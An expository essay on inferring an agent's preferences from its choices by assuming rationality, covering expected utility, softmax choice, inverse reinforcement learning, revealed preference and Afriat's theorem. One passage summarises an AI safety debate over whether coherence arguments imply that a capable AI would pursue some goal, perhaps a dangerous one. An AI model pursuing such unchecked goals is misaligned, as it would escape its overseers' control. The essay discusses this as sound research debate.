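# Inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour by assuming it is rational

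## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

We can infer what an agent wants from what it does if we assume that it roughly does what serves its ends. A shopper who pays extra for the quieter dishwasher, for example, presumably cares about noise. Economists reason this way about consumers and workers, and philosophers of mind about anything that has beliefs and desires. Computer scientists use the same reasoning to have machines learn people's goals, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the work in economics and computer science and find that the two fields began independently but arrived at much the same mathematics.

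Both fields start from the rationality assumption, which is that an agent's actions are the best, or nearly the best, by its own preferences given its beliefs. The assumption is about how an agent pursues its goals, whatever they are, so someone who wants only a complete collection of bottle tops and pursues it sensibly is rational in this sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity capable of deliberation and action, usually an individual person. People also infer the preferences of animals, firms and computer programs. A preference is an agent's ranking of X above Y, whether or not X is really better. Scholars disagree over what preferences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a behaviourist view, that preferences only capture patterns in choice, and a mentalist view, that they are states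 of mind that lie behind the choices. On the mentalist view, an observer could have a perfect record of someone's choices and still get the preferences wrong.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Beliefs enter as probabilities: to believe that rain is unlikely is to give it, say, a probability of 10%. Expected utility combines the two. For an act A it is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is if it does A:

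EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

The standard rule of rational choice is to take the action with the highest expected utility. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation the agent might face.

### The observer's standpoint

An observer has the outside view of an agent when she can see its situation and its actions but not its reasoning. (Forecasters use the same phrase for a different thing, a method of predicting from the record of similar cases.) For example, a woman who watches from her window as a neighbour leaves for work can see the sky and his umbrella, but not what he was thinking before he left.

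Expected utility restricts what an agent does, not how it decides, so this ignorance is less of a problem. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that an agent can satisfy the rule without calculating anything. Most people brush their teeth in the morning out of habit, and this may well be the same act they would have chosen after a long calculation.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a general method for predicting behaviour, which he calls the "intentional stance". The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act to further its goals. She "starts with the ideal of perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate". Dennett mostly uses the method to predict actions from beliefs and desires. To infer preferences,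 the observer works backwards from the action to the desires.

To infer an agent's preferences, an observer needs an observed action, an assumption about what the agent believed, and a choice rule, which is the observer's model of how preferences and beliefs produce actions. Together, these limit what the agent's utilities could be. Dennett's rule of thumb for beliefs is to credit the agent with all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. For example, the observer would assume that a man who has just read the forecast believes it. The assumption that the agent is rational is part of the choice rule.

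### An umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. Staying dry without carrying an umbrella has a utility of 10, staying dry with one has a utility of 5, and getting wet has a utility of 0. The chance of rain is 60%. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

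Now suppose an observer knows everything except how much the walker minds carrying the umbrella. Let x be the utility of being dry with an umbrella.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | x | x |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

If the walker thinks that rain has probability p, taking the umbrella has expected utility x and leaving it has 10 × (1 − p). One morning the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain and he takes it. By the choice rule, taking it was at least as good as leaving it, so x is at least 7. On another morning the chance is 10% and he leaves it, so x is at most 9 and therefore lies between 7 and 9.

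The 10 and the 0 reflect only the walker's preference for being dry over being wet. A utility scale, like a temperature scale, has no natural zero or unit, so the observer can assign any two numbers to these outcomes as long as the preferred one gets the higher number. The informative part is where the third outcome falls between them, and its rank alone is not enough. The encyclopedia repeats the 60% case with utilities of 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0. The ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4 for taking it.

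If x were 8, the walker would accept a risk of rain of up to 20% to keep his hands free. With x between 7 and 9, the highest risk he will accept is between 10% and 30%.

These conclusions depend on what the observer assumes he believes. Suppose he misheard the forecast on the first morning and thought rain was 60% likely. Then taking the umbrella shows only that x is at least 4, and the range widens to between 4 and 9, even though the observer at the window sees the same behaviour. An observer who wrongly assumes he believed the true forecast will conclude that he hardly minds umbrellas, when he may mind them a good deal and have taken one because he thought rain was likely.

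### Nearly rational choice

Real people do not choose the same thing every time, even in situations that look identical. Under the strict rule a single slip can wreck the inference: if the walker once forgets his umbrella on a day with a 50% chance of rain, x would have to be at most 5, which contradicts what he did at 30%. Most applied work therefore uses a softer rule, softmax choice, on which better actions are exponentially more likely but no action is impossible:

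P(a) = exp(EU(a)/σ) / Σ exp(EU(b)/σ), summing over every available action b

As the noise scale σ approaches zero, the agent becomes certain to pick the best action, and as σ grows, all actions become closer to equally likely. Many researchers write the formula with β = 1/σ, call β the rationality parameter, and call the rule Boltzmann rationality, after the distribution in physics that has the same form.

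If x is 8, the chance of rain is 30% and the noise scale is 1, the umbrella has expected utility 8 and going without has 7. The walker then takes the umbrella with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁷), about 73%. If x were 5, he would take it only about 12% of the time. Seeing him take it once therefore favours 8 over 5 by roughly six to one, whereas the strict rule would have excluded 5 altogether. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman describe the general procedure in Bayesian terms. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate utility function before seeing any choices, then works out how likely the observed choices are under each candidate, and so reasons backwards from choices to utilities.

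The observer has to assume a noise scale unless the data are rich enough to estimate it. Suppose the walker takes his umbrella on 73% of the days with a 30% chance of rain. This implies that x is 8 if σ = 1, but 9 if σ = 2. Observing him on days with a 10% chance of rain would distinguish the two cases, since he would take the umbrella about 27% of the time if σ = 1 and half the time if σ = 2.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) collects the usual justifications for this formula. Among distributions that match certain features of the observed behaviour, softmax has the maximum entropy, which roughly means that it adds the least further structure. It also follows from a model in which the agent must spend energy to find out which option is best. Economists derive softmax from a different kind of model, which Rawat and Rust describe. The agent always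 takes the best action, but some of what it cares about at the time is hidden from the observer. If these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the agent's choices look exactly like softmax to the observer.

So on the 27% of mornings when the walker leaves his umbrella behind, he may be making a mistake, or he may have a heavy box to carry. The same formula describes both cases, and the observer cannot tell them apart from the frequencies, though the difference may matter a great deal to her.

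Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule is too simple for people, because people often depart from the best choice in systematic ways, such as reliably overestimating small risks, which random noise does not describe. Softmax is still the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. This work usually assumes the same noise level for every choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues instead for varying the level with context and assuming more noise where cognitive biases are likely to distort judgement, so that those choices count for less.

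### Choices that unfold over time

Many actions matter mainly for what they make possible later, and to read preferences from them an observer needs a model of sequences. The usual one is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S the world can be in, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a) that gives the immediate payoff, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks payoffs the further off they are. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the present state and action and not on the earlier history. The agent's policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the value of following it from state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

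V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

A rational agent follows a policy that makes this sum as large as possible. The worth of a single action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′

When an agent makes softmax choices in a Markov decision process, Q replaces expected utility in the formula, and V has to account for the noise in the agent's later choices.

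An observer who considers an action's later consequences can draw a different conclusion about the reward. Suppose the morning will certainly be dry, the evening has a 50% chance of rain, and the walker will have his umbrella in the evening only if he takes it in the morning. He takes it. An observer who looked only at the morning would conclude that x is at least 10, meaning that he likes carrying umbrellas for their own sake. An observer who models the whole day compares x + γx for taking it with 10 + γ × 5 for leaving it. If γ is 0.9, the choice implies only that x is at least about 7.6. To infer anything about the reward, this observer must assume or estimate the discount factor γ as well as the walker's beliefs.

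### What the answer is for

An inferred utility function that predicts an agent's behaviour well enough may be useless for helping the agent or judging how well its life is going.

Prediction is the least demanding use of inferred preferences. If x lies between 7 and 9, the walker will take his umbrella when the chance of rain is 50%, even though the observer has never seen him on such a day. A tally of his past behaviour could not support that prediction. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which had taxed new cars heavily for so long that there was little evidence of what a lower rate would do. Economists estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax, then computed how they would behave under rates the country had not tried.

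Helping someone requires knowing more about them than predicting what they will do. Suppose that Ana believes the forecast and has an x of 7.5, while Ben takes every chance of rain to be twice what it is and has an x of 5. Both carry an umbrella only when the forecast is above 25%, so either description predicts both of them equally well from the forecast. But when the chance of rain really is 30%, going without an umbrella has an expected value of 7. Ana is right to carry hers, since 7 is less than her x, and Ben would do better without his, since 7 is more than his. A friend, or a machine built to assist them, has to know which description fits which person. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, makes the same distinction. Dennett's stance is meant for predicting behaviour, whereas an observer who wants to satisfy someone's preferences needs to know the preferences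 themselves, and a description that predicts well may not include them.

Inferring a person's welfare from her preferences takes a further step. Ana may carry the umbrella for a colleague who always forgets one. Her choice then reflects a real preference, and helping her means respecting it, but getting wet on the way home because she shared the umbrella does not necessarily make her better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences makes the general point that people's choices express concern for others, views about justice and commitments to tradition as well as self-interest, so a notion of preference that closely follows choice will differ from welfare. Some philosophers hold that a person's welfare is simply the satisfaction of her wishes, which would remove much of this difference, but they usually add that the wishes must first be corrected for misinformation, and behaviour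 alone does not supply the corrections.

For all of these purposes, the observer relied on a choice rule that she had assumed before she watched the walker. His behaviour could have conflicted with that rule. If he had taken the umbrella at 10% and left it at 30%, x would have had to be both at least 9 and at most 7. Even then, she could have kept the rule by supposing that he had misread the forecasts or that he enjoys a little rain. Some theorists claim that any behaviour fits some utility function. What, then, justifies her assumption that he is rational?

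## Why behaviour does not at once refute the assumption

The observer could defend her assumption that the walker is rational by pointing out that nothing he does is likely to disprove it. His behaviour would soon disprove other flattering assumptions about him.

If an observer assumes that an agent always does what is best by his own preferences, she has nothing to check this against, because his preferences are what she is trying to find out. When he carries an umbrella under a cloudless sky, he may like carrying umbrellas, so his behaviour doesn't refute the assumption. She could test assumptions about his beliefs or skill more easily. If she assumed that he always knows whether it will rain, she would have to give that up the first time he told a friend to expect a dry day and it poured. Seeing him lose to a beginner would likewise refute the assumption that he plays perfect chess.

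*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes the classic passage from 1740 in which David Hume says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. Hume thought a desire is unreasonable only when it comes with a false judgement, and even then the judgement is the unreasonable part. Many decision theorists hold a version of this view called moderate Humeanism, on which any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another.

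The checks on belief and skill also require assumptions about what a person wants. The man who misled his friend may have enjoyed it, and the man who lost to a beginner may have been letting his daughter win. An observer who assumed nothing about preferences could attribute the same behaviour to an all-knowing grandmaster who likes misleading people and losing at chess. We usually assume that people who enter chess tournaments want to win, so we can infer something about their skill from a lost game. An observer who is trying to infer preferences cannot assume them in this way.

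### A reward for every policy

There is a general recipe for making any behaviour rational. Take a policy π that picks one action in every state, however foolish, and define the reward as

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π receives a reward of 1 at every step, so the value of its policy is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. No policy can do better, because the reward at each step is at most 1, and each departure from π at step t, counting from zero, lowers the value by γᵗ. So π is the only best policy for this reward. If the agent's actions depend on the whole history, not just the present state, the observer can define the reward over histories in the same way. If the agent sometimes randomises, she can give a reward of 1 to every action it might take, though many other policies are then equally good.

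Softmax choice is just as hard to refute. In a single choice, the observer can match any set of nonzero frequencies by setting each action's utility to σ times the logarithm of its frequency.

The recipe works for the walker who takes his umbrella when the chance of rain is 10% and leaves it when the chance is 30%. No single value of x, the utility of being dry with an umbrella, fits both choices. But both are rational if his utility is 1 for carrying an umbrella under a 10% forecast or going without one under a 30% forecast, and 0 for doing the reverse. The contradiction arose only because the observer had assumed that he minds carrying an umbrella equally on both mornings. She can always drop that assumption and still assume he is rational.

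### What a perfect fit is worth

The recipe proves that the rationality assumption is consistent with any data. This does not imply that the assumption is informative, or that an observer who relies on it will learn what the agent really wants.

The assumption is informative only if it rules out some behaviour. An observer who uses the recipe cannot predict what the walker will do when the chance of rain is 20%, because she has to see what he does before she can write down the reward. She could use her earlier estimate of x to predict what he would do on new days, but only because she supposed that he weighs one fixed dislike of umbrellas against the risk of getting wet.

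An informative description of an agent's preferences can still be false. *toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes a man bidding for chocolate at an auction where his best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to him. He values his favourite kind at €40 and the other kind at €30, but he is prone to anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just heard. If the announcer mentions 60, he bids €10 more, and if the announcer mentions 0, he bids €10 less. A second man might have no such bias but enjoy naming prices close to the number he has just heard. The two men can make the same bids, and an observer who assumes rationality will conclude that both enjoy this. She will predict their bids correctly, but if she bids on their behalf, she should ignore the announcer for the first man and not for the second.

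Armstrong holds that to say someone has certain preferences is to take a stance towards them, so there is no fact here for the observer to get wrong. On this view, a superintelligent AI that had watched every video feed in the world could conclude that humans are fully rational without being mistaken. This is hard to accept about the first bidder, who would presumably be annoyed to learn that an irrelevant number had cost him €10. But his annoyance is also behaviour, and an observer could attribute to him a preference that explains it too.

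### The charge of emptiness

Critics of the rationality assumption often complain that it can explain anything. Hodgson (2003), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, makes this complaint about the social sciences, where rational choice theory has spread from economics into politics and sociology. Some early models of voting predicted that nobody would turn out in a large election, because voting takes time and one vote hardly ever changes the result. Since many people do vote, political theorists supposed that people also get utility from the act of voting itself. With a suitable amount of this utility, the models came closer to real turnouts, so theorists could reject the early models and still assume that voters maximise utility.

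Hodgson, drawing on the economist Mark Blaug, argues that the predictions all come from the extra assumptions about what people care about and what constrains them. The economist Lawrence Boland had explained why no observation could settle the matter. If a critic claims to have found a consumer who maximises nothing, a defender can always ask how the critic knows the consumer isn't maximising something. Boland added that the assumption is unfalsifiable but not a tautology, since people might in fact maximise nothing. That seems right if maximising means having some aim and pursuing it. If it only means that some utility function fits the behaviour, the recipe above makes the assumption true of every person, stone and river.

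I doubt that needing extra assumptions is enough to make a theory empty.

The rationality assumption can't be used to predict behaviour until someone specifies what the agent wants, just as Newton's second law can't be used to predict motion until someone specifies the forces. Few people consider this a flaw in Newton's law, but physicists have a short list of forces that applies everywhere, and nobody has a comparable list of human wants.

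The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), brought the charge against consistency itself. In his example, as Mamou retells it, Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences run in a circle, so no assignment of utilities to the three outcomes can fit them. Maurice replies that there are really four outcomes. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering he looks like a coward, but if he stays at home when he could have gone to Rome he does not. The circle then becomes a ranking:

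home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

This seems fair to Maurice and to the polite guest in an example of Amartya Sen's. The guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but takes the small apple when offered only the two apples, to leave the big one for the host. Broome asks where this will end, since anyone whose preferences run in a circle can split outcomes in this way, and then the rule against circles excludes nobody.

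Broome suggests two remedies. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between two outcomes unless the difference gives them a reason to prefer one. Both remedies require us to judge which preferences are rational in themselves, but Hume's followers hold that no preference is irrational in itself. Broome concludes that they must either accept every pattern of choice as rational or stop following Hume.

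James Dreier tried to save the Humean position by asking whether Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares about what he would be turning down. If Maurice had never noticed the circle in his preferences, or had noticed and did not care, he is irrational after all. To pass the test, he must prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, a choice that nobody could ever offer him. Mamou objects that the test fails for Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice, but because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. In her case Rome, rather than home, should count as two outcomes. The problem is worse for an observer with the outside view, who sees the same choices from both and cannot ask either of them anything.

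A similar dispute arose in AI safety. Some researchers had relied on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent will throw away something it values unless it maximises expected utility. Maurice, for example, might pay a little for each swap around his circle and end up where he began, but poorer. This suggested to them that a very capable AI would maximise expected utility and would therefore pursue some goal, perhaps a dangerous one. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the reply by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising some utility function does not show that a system has a goal. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues instead that coherence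 arguments do give some reason to expect goals. But Shah's logical point stands, and anyone who argues from utility functions to goals has to say something about which utility functions are likely.

### How the assumption can fail

One way to give the assumption some content is to limit what utilities may depend on. Suppose a traveller can choose between the coast and the mountains at two different junctions, and goes to the coast from one and to the mountains from the other. If he is rational and his utility depends only on where he ends up, he must be indifferent between the two places. An observer who has reason to think he is not indifferent can then conclude that he has made a mistake. Economists limit utility in a similar way when they let it depend only on the goods a consumer ends up with, and her purchases can then violate the consistency axioms of choice theory. But the restriction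 may be false, and an observer who does not let utilities depend on the rejected alternative will wrongly judge the polite guest irrational.

She could instead allow any utility function but favour simple ones. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as maximising expected utility. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot. A program that models the whole world and picks the action with the best consequences, according to a utility function that favours exactly those twitches, would make the same predictions but be much longer, so the robot is not goal-directed by this standard. A chess program is goal-directed, since it is far easier to predict its moves by asking what would win than by working through its code.

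A program's length depends on the programming language, though only up to a fixed amount. A version of the proposal that asks which model is most useful to a particular observer has a bigger problem. Shah pointed out that many people's best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but this gives them no reason to fear it. Choosing the simplest model may not lead to the true preferences either, since Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that simplicity alone cannot separate an agent's preferences from its biases.

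The most developed reply treats "rational agent" and "mere mechanism" as competing explanations of the same behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without search, so it merely reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than the enormous list of numbers needed to describe it mechanically.

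They turned this into a calculation and tried it on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device, in their sense, chooses its next move from what is directly in front of it and the move it has just made. Even without randomness there are about 280 trillion rules of this kind. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons and usually takes a best step towards it, with an unknown rate of error. Orseau and colleagues worked out how probable the observed moves were on average across all devices, M_d, and across all agents, M_g. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives

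P(agent, given the moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The devices can produce almost any path, so they assign little probability to each one. A path towards a balloon can therefore be more probable if it came from an agent heading for the balloon, even though some device would have made the same moves.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
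| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

So the hypothesis of a roughly rational agent can lose badly, but the third row shows that it can also win when the agent is far from perfect. In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to a different one. The device hypothesis explained this path much better when Orseau and colleagues required agents to keep a single goal, but the agent hypothesis explained it much better when they let agents occasionally change goals.

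The result depends heavily on the list of goals. If the list had included running in circles, the result in the first row might have been reversed. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. Their comparison also does not include agents with a systematic bias, so an observer could use it to infer that the chocolate bidder is an agent, but not which of the two men he is.

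### Interpreting other people

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for evidence that people are rational. Donald Davidson held that we cannot see someone as having beliefs and desires without assuming that these mostly make sense, which is part of what he called the principle of charity. Tiefensee (2015), in *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, illustrates the view with a man who drinks a glass of water. We credit him with wanting water and believing that the glass contains it because together these make sense of his drinking. We could not attribute either to him if we did not expect his beliefs, desires and actions to fit together.

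Tiefensee concludes that the assumption is a normative standard that anything must meet, at least roughly, to count as an agent, rather than an empirical claim or a convenient fiction. On this view, experiments cannot refute it. People can still be irrational in particular respects, through weakness of will or wishful thinking, but not in every respect. This would explain why a careful observer revises her view of the walker's wishes before she stops assuming he is rational. The standard does not settle how much irrationality she should allow, which Tiefensee treats as a further normative question. It also does not prevent her from attributing to him a desire to carry umbrellas on exactly the days when he carries them.

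Dennett offers a more practical justification, that the intentional stance is worth taking towards anything whose behaviour it helps us to predict. We can drop it when a mechanical description works better. A desire that the observer infers only after seeing the behaviour fails this test, because it does not help us to predict anything.

David Lewis limited the desires that we may attribute to a person. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974) he asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The beliefs and desires attributed to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does, but they should also be roughly the ones we would have had in his place. In a later paper Lewis gave the example of a person who wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. In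 anyone born on another day, this desire leads to the same behaviour as simply wanting a long life, but we should attribute the simpler desire. The same reasoning would rule out a reward for doing whatever one happens to do.

Lewis's approach gives the observer answers by letting her own view of what is worth wanting count as evidence, so it will mislead her about people whose tastes really are strange. Armstrong suggests that it still works so well between humans because evolution gave us machinery for modelling other people as being like ourselves. Since they are like us, this gives decent predictions. We then feel that we are simply seeing what others want, though the same machinery also led people to see an angry god in a thunderstorm.

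### States of mind or summaries of choice

Whether the observer can be wrong about someone's preferences depends partly on whether preferences are states of mind or summaries of choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes the first view, mentalism. He holds that preferences are total comparative evaluations, meaning that to prefer one option to another is to judge it better, all things considered. Many economists take the second view, behaviourism. On this view, if the two chocolate bidders would choose alike in every possible situation, they have the same preferences and there is nothing more to discover about them.

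Most philosophers side with Hausman because they want decision theory to explain actions as we ordinarily do, by the beliefs and desires behind them. Lewis called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, shares this aim but thinks the economists' definition serves it better. Ordinary explanations cite broad desires, such as wanting some coffee. The preferences in decision theory have much more specific objects, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. People who reach for the coffee pot without much thought, or even for a good reason, need not have such detailed attitudes. Thoma therefore recommends treating these detailed preferences as summaries of choice and inferring the broader desires from the pattern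 they form.

Economists can then apply the theory to any creature that chooses consistently, and they have applied it to rats and pigeons. But even an observer who summarises choices accurately still has to infer the desires behind them, and she can get those wrong. She can hardly be wrong that Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering, but she may be wrong that he does so to seem cultured.

### One box or two

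So far the observer has known what rational choice is and has been uncertain only about what the agent wants and believes. But philosophers disagree about what rational choice is, and Newcomb's problem is the standard case. A woman faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and she may take either the opaque box alone or both. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1 million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that one, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both.

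Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she should take one. Causal decision theory ranks acts only by what they cause. Her choice cannot change whether the million is already in the box, and she gets $1,000 more by taking both in either case, so she should take both.

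Suppose the observer sees her take one box. She may be an evidential reasoner who wants money, or a causal reasoner who values taking only one box at more than $1,000, perhaps because taking both seems greedy. Both descriptions make her perfectly rational but give her different preferences.

More observations help only if the observer limits which preferences the agent could have. If the predictor did no better than a coin toss, an evidential reasoner would take both boxes, while a causal reasoner who simply likes taking one box would still take one. But a causal reasoner who likes taking one box only when the predictor is reliable would also switch to taking both. The observer will probably dismiss that preference as silly, but in doing so she relies on Lewis's kind of limit.

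Real people may fit neither description. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that, in an undergraduate class, few of the students who favoured one box were evidential reasoners. The students argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also favours taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where evidential decision theory recommends taking both. An observer who watched them choose in the original problem and assumed that one-boxers reason evidentially would have been wrong about most of them.

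### An agent who has not decided yet

The assumption that an agent does what is best by its own preferences can help an observer interpret a past action, but it can't help the agent decide what to do. If the walker is deciding whether to take his umbrella, the assumption implies only that whatever he does will be what he most prefers. His preferences can guide his choice only if he could fail to act on them.

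We also use the word "rational" to criticise. Tiefensee gives the example of John, who intends to go to Berlin and agrees that the train is the most rational way to get there. We expect him to take the train, and if he drives instead, we think something has gone wrong. An observer who explains his choice by crediting him with a love of driving can no longer say that something has gone wrong, and John could not use her standard of rationality to correct himself.

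The walker can still learn something from his own past. If he remembers taking the umbrella at 30%, and assumes he minds carrying it as much today as he did then, he can conclude that he should take it at 40%. But he also has to assume that he chose well that morning, and unlike the observer at the window, he may remember grabbing the umbrella without thinking.

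## Theorems on what choices reveal about utilities and beliefs

Economists have worked out exactly which purchases contradict rationality, assuming that utility depends only on the quantities of goods a person buys and that people prefer more to less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that the theory can't be tested without a condition like the second, since a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles of goods could rationally buy any of them.

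### Purchases that contradict each other

Suppose a man buys 4 kilos of rice and 1 of beans when rice costs €2 a kilo and beans cost €1. A week later the prices have swapped, and he buys 1 kilo of rice and 4 of beans.

| Prices | Cost of 4 rice, 1 beans | Cost of 1 rice, 4 beans | What he bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice €2, beans €1 | €9 | €6 | 4 rice, 1 beans |
| Rice €1, beans €2 | €6 | €9 | 1 rice, 4 beans |

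When rice was expensive, he could have bought the bean-heavy bundle and spent the remaining €3 on more of both foods. If he prefers more to less and bought the best bundle he could afford, he must strictly prefer the rice-heavy one. By the same reasoning, his purchase when beans were expensive implies that he strictly prefers the bean-heavy one. No utility function over rice and beans can rank each bundle above the other.

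The weak axiom of revealed preference, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, excludes such pairs. If a buyer takes x when y costs no more, he must never take y when x costs strictly less. The man might still be rational if he had guests one week, or if he likes expensive food, since he bought more of whichever food cost more. The economists' restriction excludes these explanations by assumption, so his purchases refute only the joint claim that he is rational and has fixed tastes that depend only on the amounts of rice and beans.

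Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, recounts that Samuelson had overlooked some difficulties with three or more goods, which Hendrik Houthakker helped to resolve in 1950 with a stronger axiom. A buyer's purchases can run in a circle, like Maurice's preferences about Rome and mountaineering, even though no two of them conflict directly. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, excludes circles of any length. Write x R y if the buyer took x when y cost no more, and x P y if he took x when y cost strictly less. GARP requires that no set of purchases satisfies

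x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ and xₖ P x₁

With only two goods, the weak axiom and GARP are equivalent.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is the only restriction that utility maximisation places on a finite list of purchases. If the purchases satisfy GARP, there is a continuous utility function, increasing in every good, under which each purchase was the best the buyer could afford.

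It is easy to see why a utility maximiser satisfies GARP. Around a forbidden circle, the utility of x₁ would have to be greater than itself. To prove the converse, the observer has to construct a utility function from the purchases. She gives each purchase t a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which is roughly what an extra euro was worth to the buyer at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, these must satisfy

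uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices)

So s can be better than t only if it would have cost more when he bought t. GARP ensures that suitable numbers exist. Because there are no circles, the observer can sort the purchases into layers, begin with those to which he has revealed no other purchase strictly preferable, and work down. At each layer she makes the utility level low enough and λ large enough to satisfy the inequalities with the layers above. The utility of any bundle x is then

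U(x) = the smallest value, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices)

Purchase t has a utility of uₜ, and any bundle that cost no more has a utility of at most uₜ, so the agent could not have done better.

Suppose the man had instead bought 2 kilos of rice and 5 of beans when rice was dear, and 5 of rice and 2 of beans when beans were dear. Each bundle cost €9 when he bought it and would have cost €12 at the other prices, so neither purchase reveals a preference between them. Setting both utility levels to 0 and both λs to 1 gives, for r kilos of rice and b of beans,

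U(r, b) = the smaller of 2r + b − 9 and r + 2b − 9

Under this function the two bundles are equally good, and with €6 to spend and both foods at €1 he would buy 3 kilos of each. But the observer could raise the second bundle's utility level to 1, which changes the last term from r + 2b − 9 to r + 2b − 8. The new function fits his purchases just as well, but it ranks the second bundle higher and predicts that he would buy 3.5 kilos of rice and 2.5 of beans. Passing GARP therefore establishes that some utility function fits, but narrowing down which one can take many more purchases.

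Some utility functions cannot be told apart, however many purchases the observer sees. Afriat's construction always yields a concave function, on which a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Real tastes need not be like this. In an example that Hammond adapts from Edmond Malinvaud, dinner in Milan or dinner in Rome would be better than half a dinner in each. If a shopper always spends everything on whichever of two foods is cheaper, the utility functions r + b and r² + b², where r and b are the kilos of each food, both fit every purchase she could make. Someone packing a food parcel for her would want to know which is right, because under r + b she would be just as happy with 2 kilos of each food as with 4 kilos of one, while under r² + b² the mixed parcel would give her only half the utility.

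A rational buyer can also violate GARP when goods come only in whole units. Suppose a woman likes apples and pears equally. She buys an apple for €3 when a pear costs €2, and later a pear for €3 when an apple costs €2. This violates GARP, but if she has only €3 each time and nothing else to spend the change on, she loses nothing by choosing the more expensive fruit. Dziewulski and colleagues report a proof that this problem disappears if she can also buy at least one good in any quantity, even if the observer never sees her buy it.

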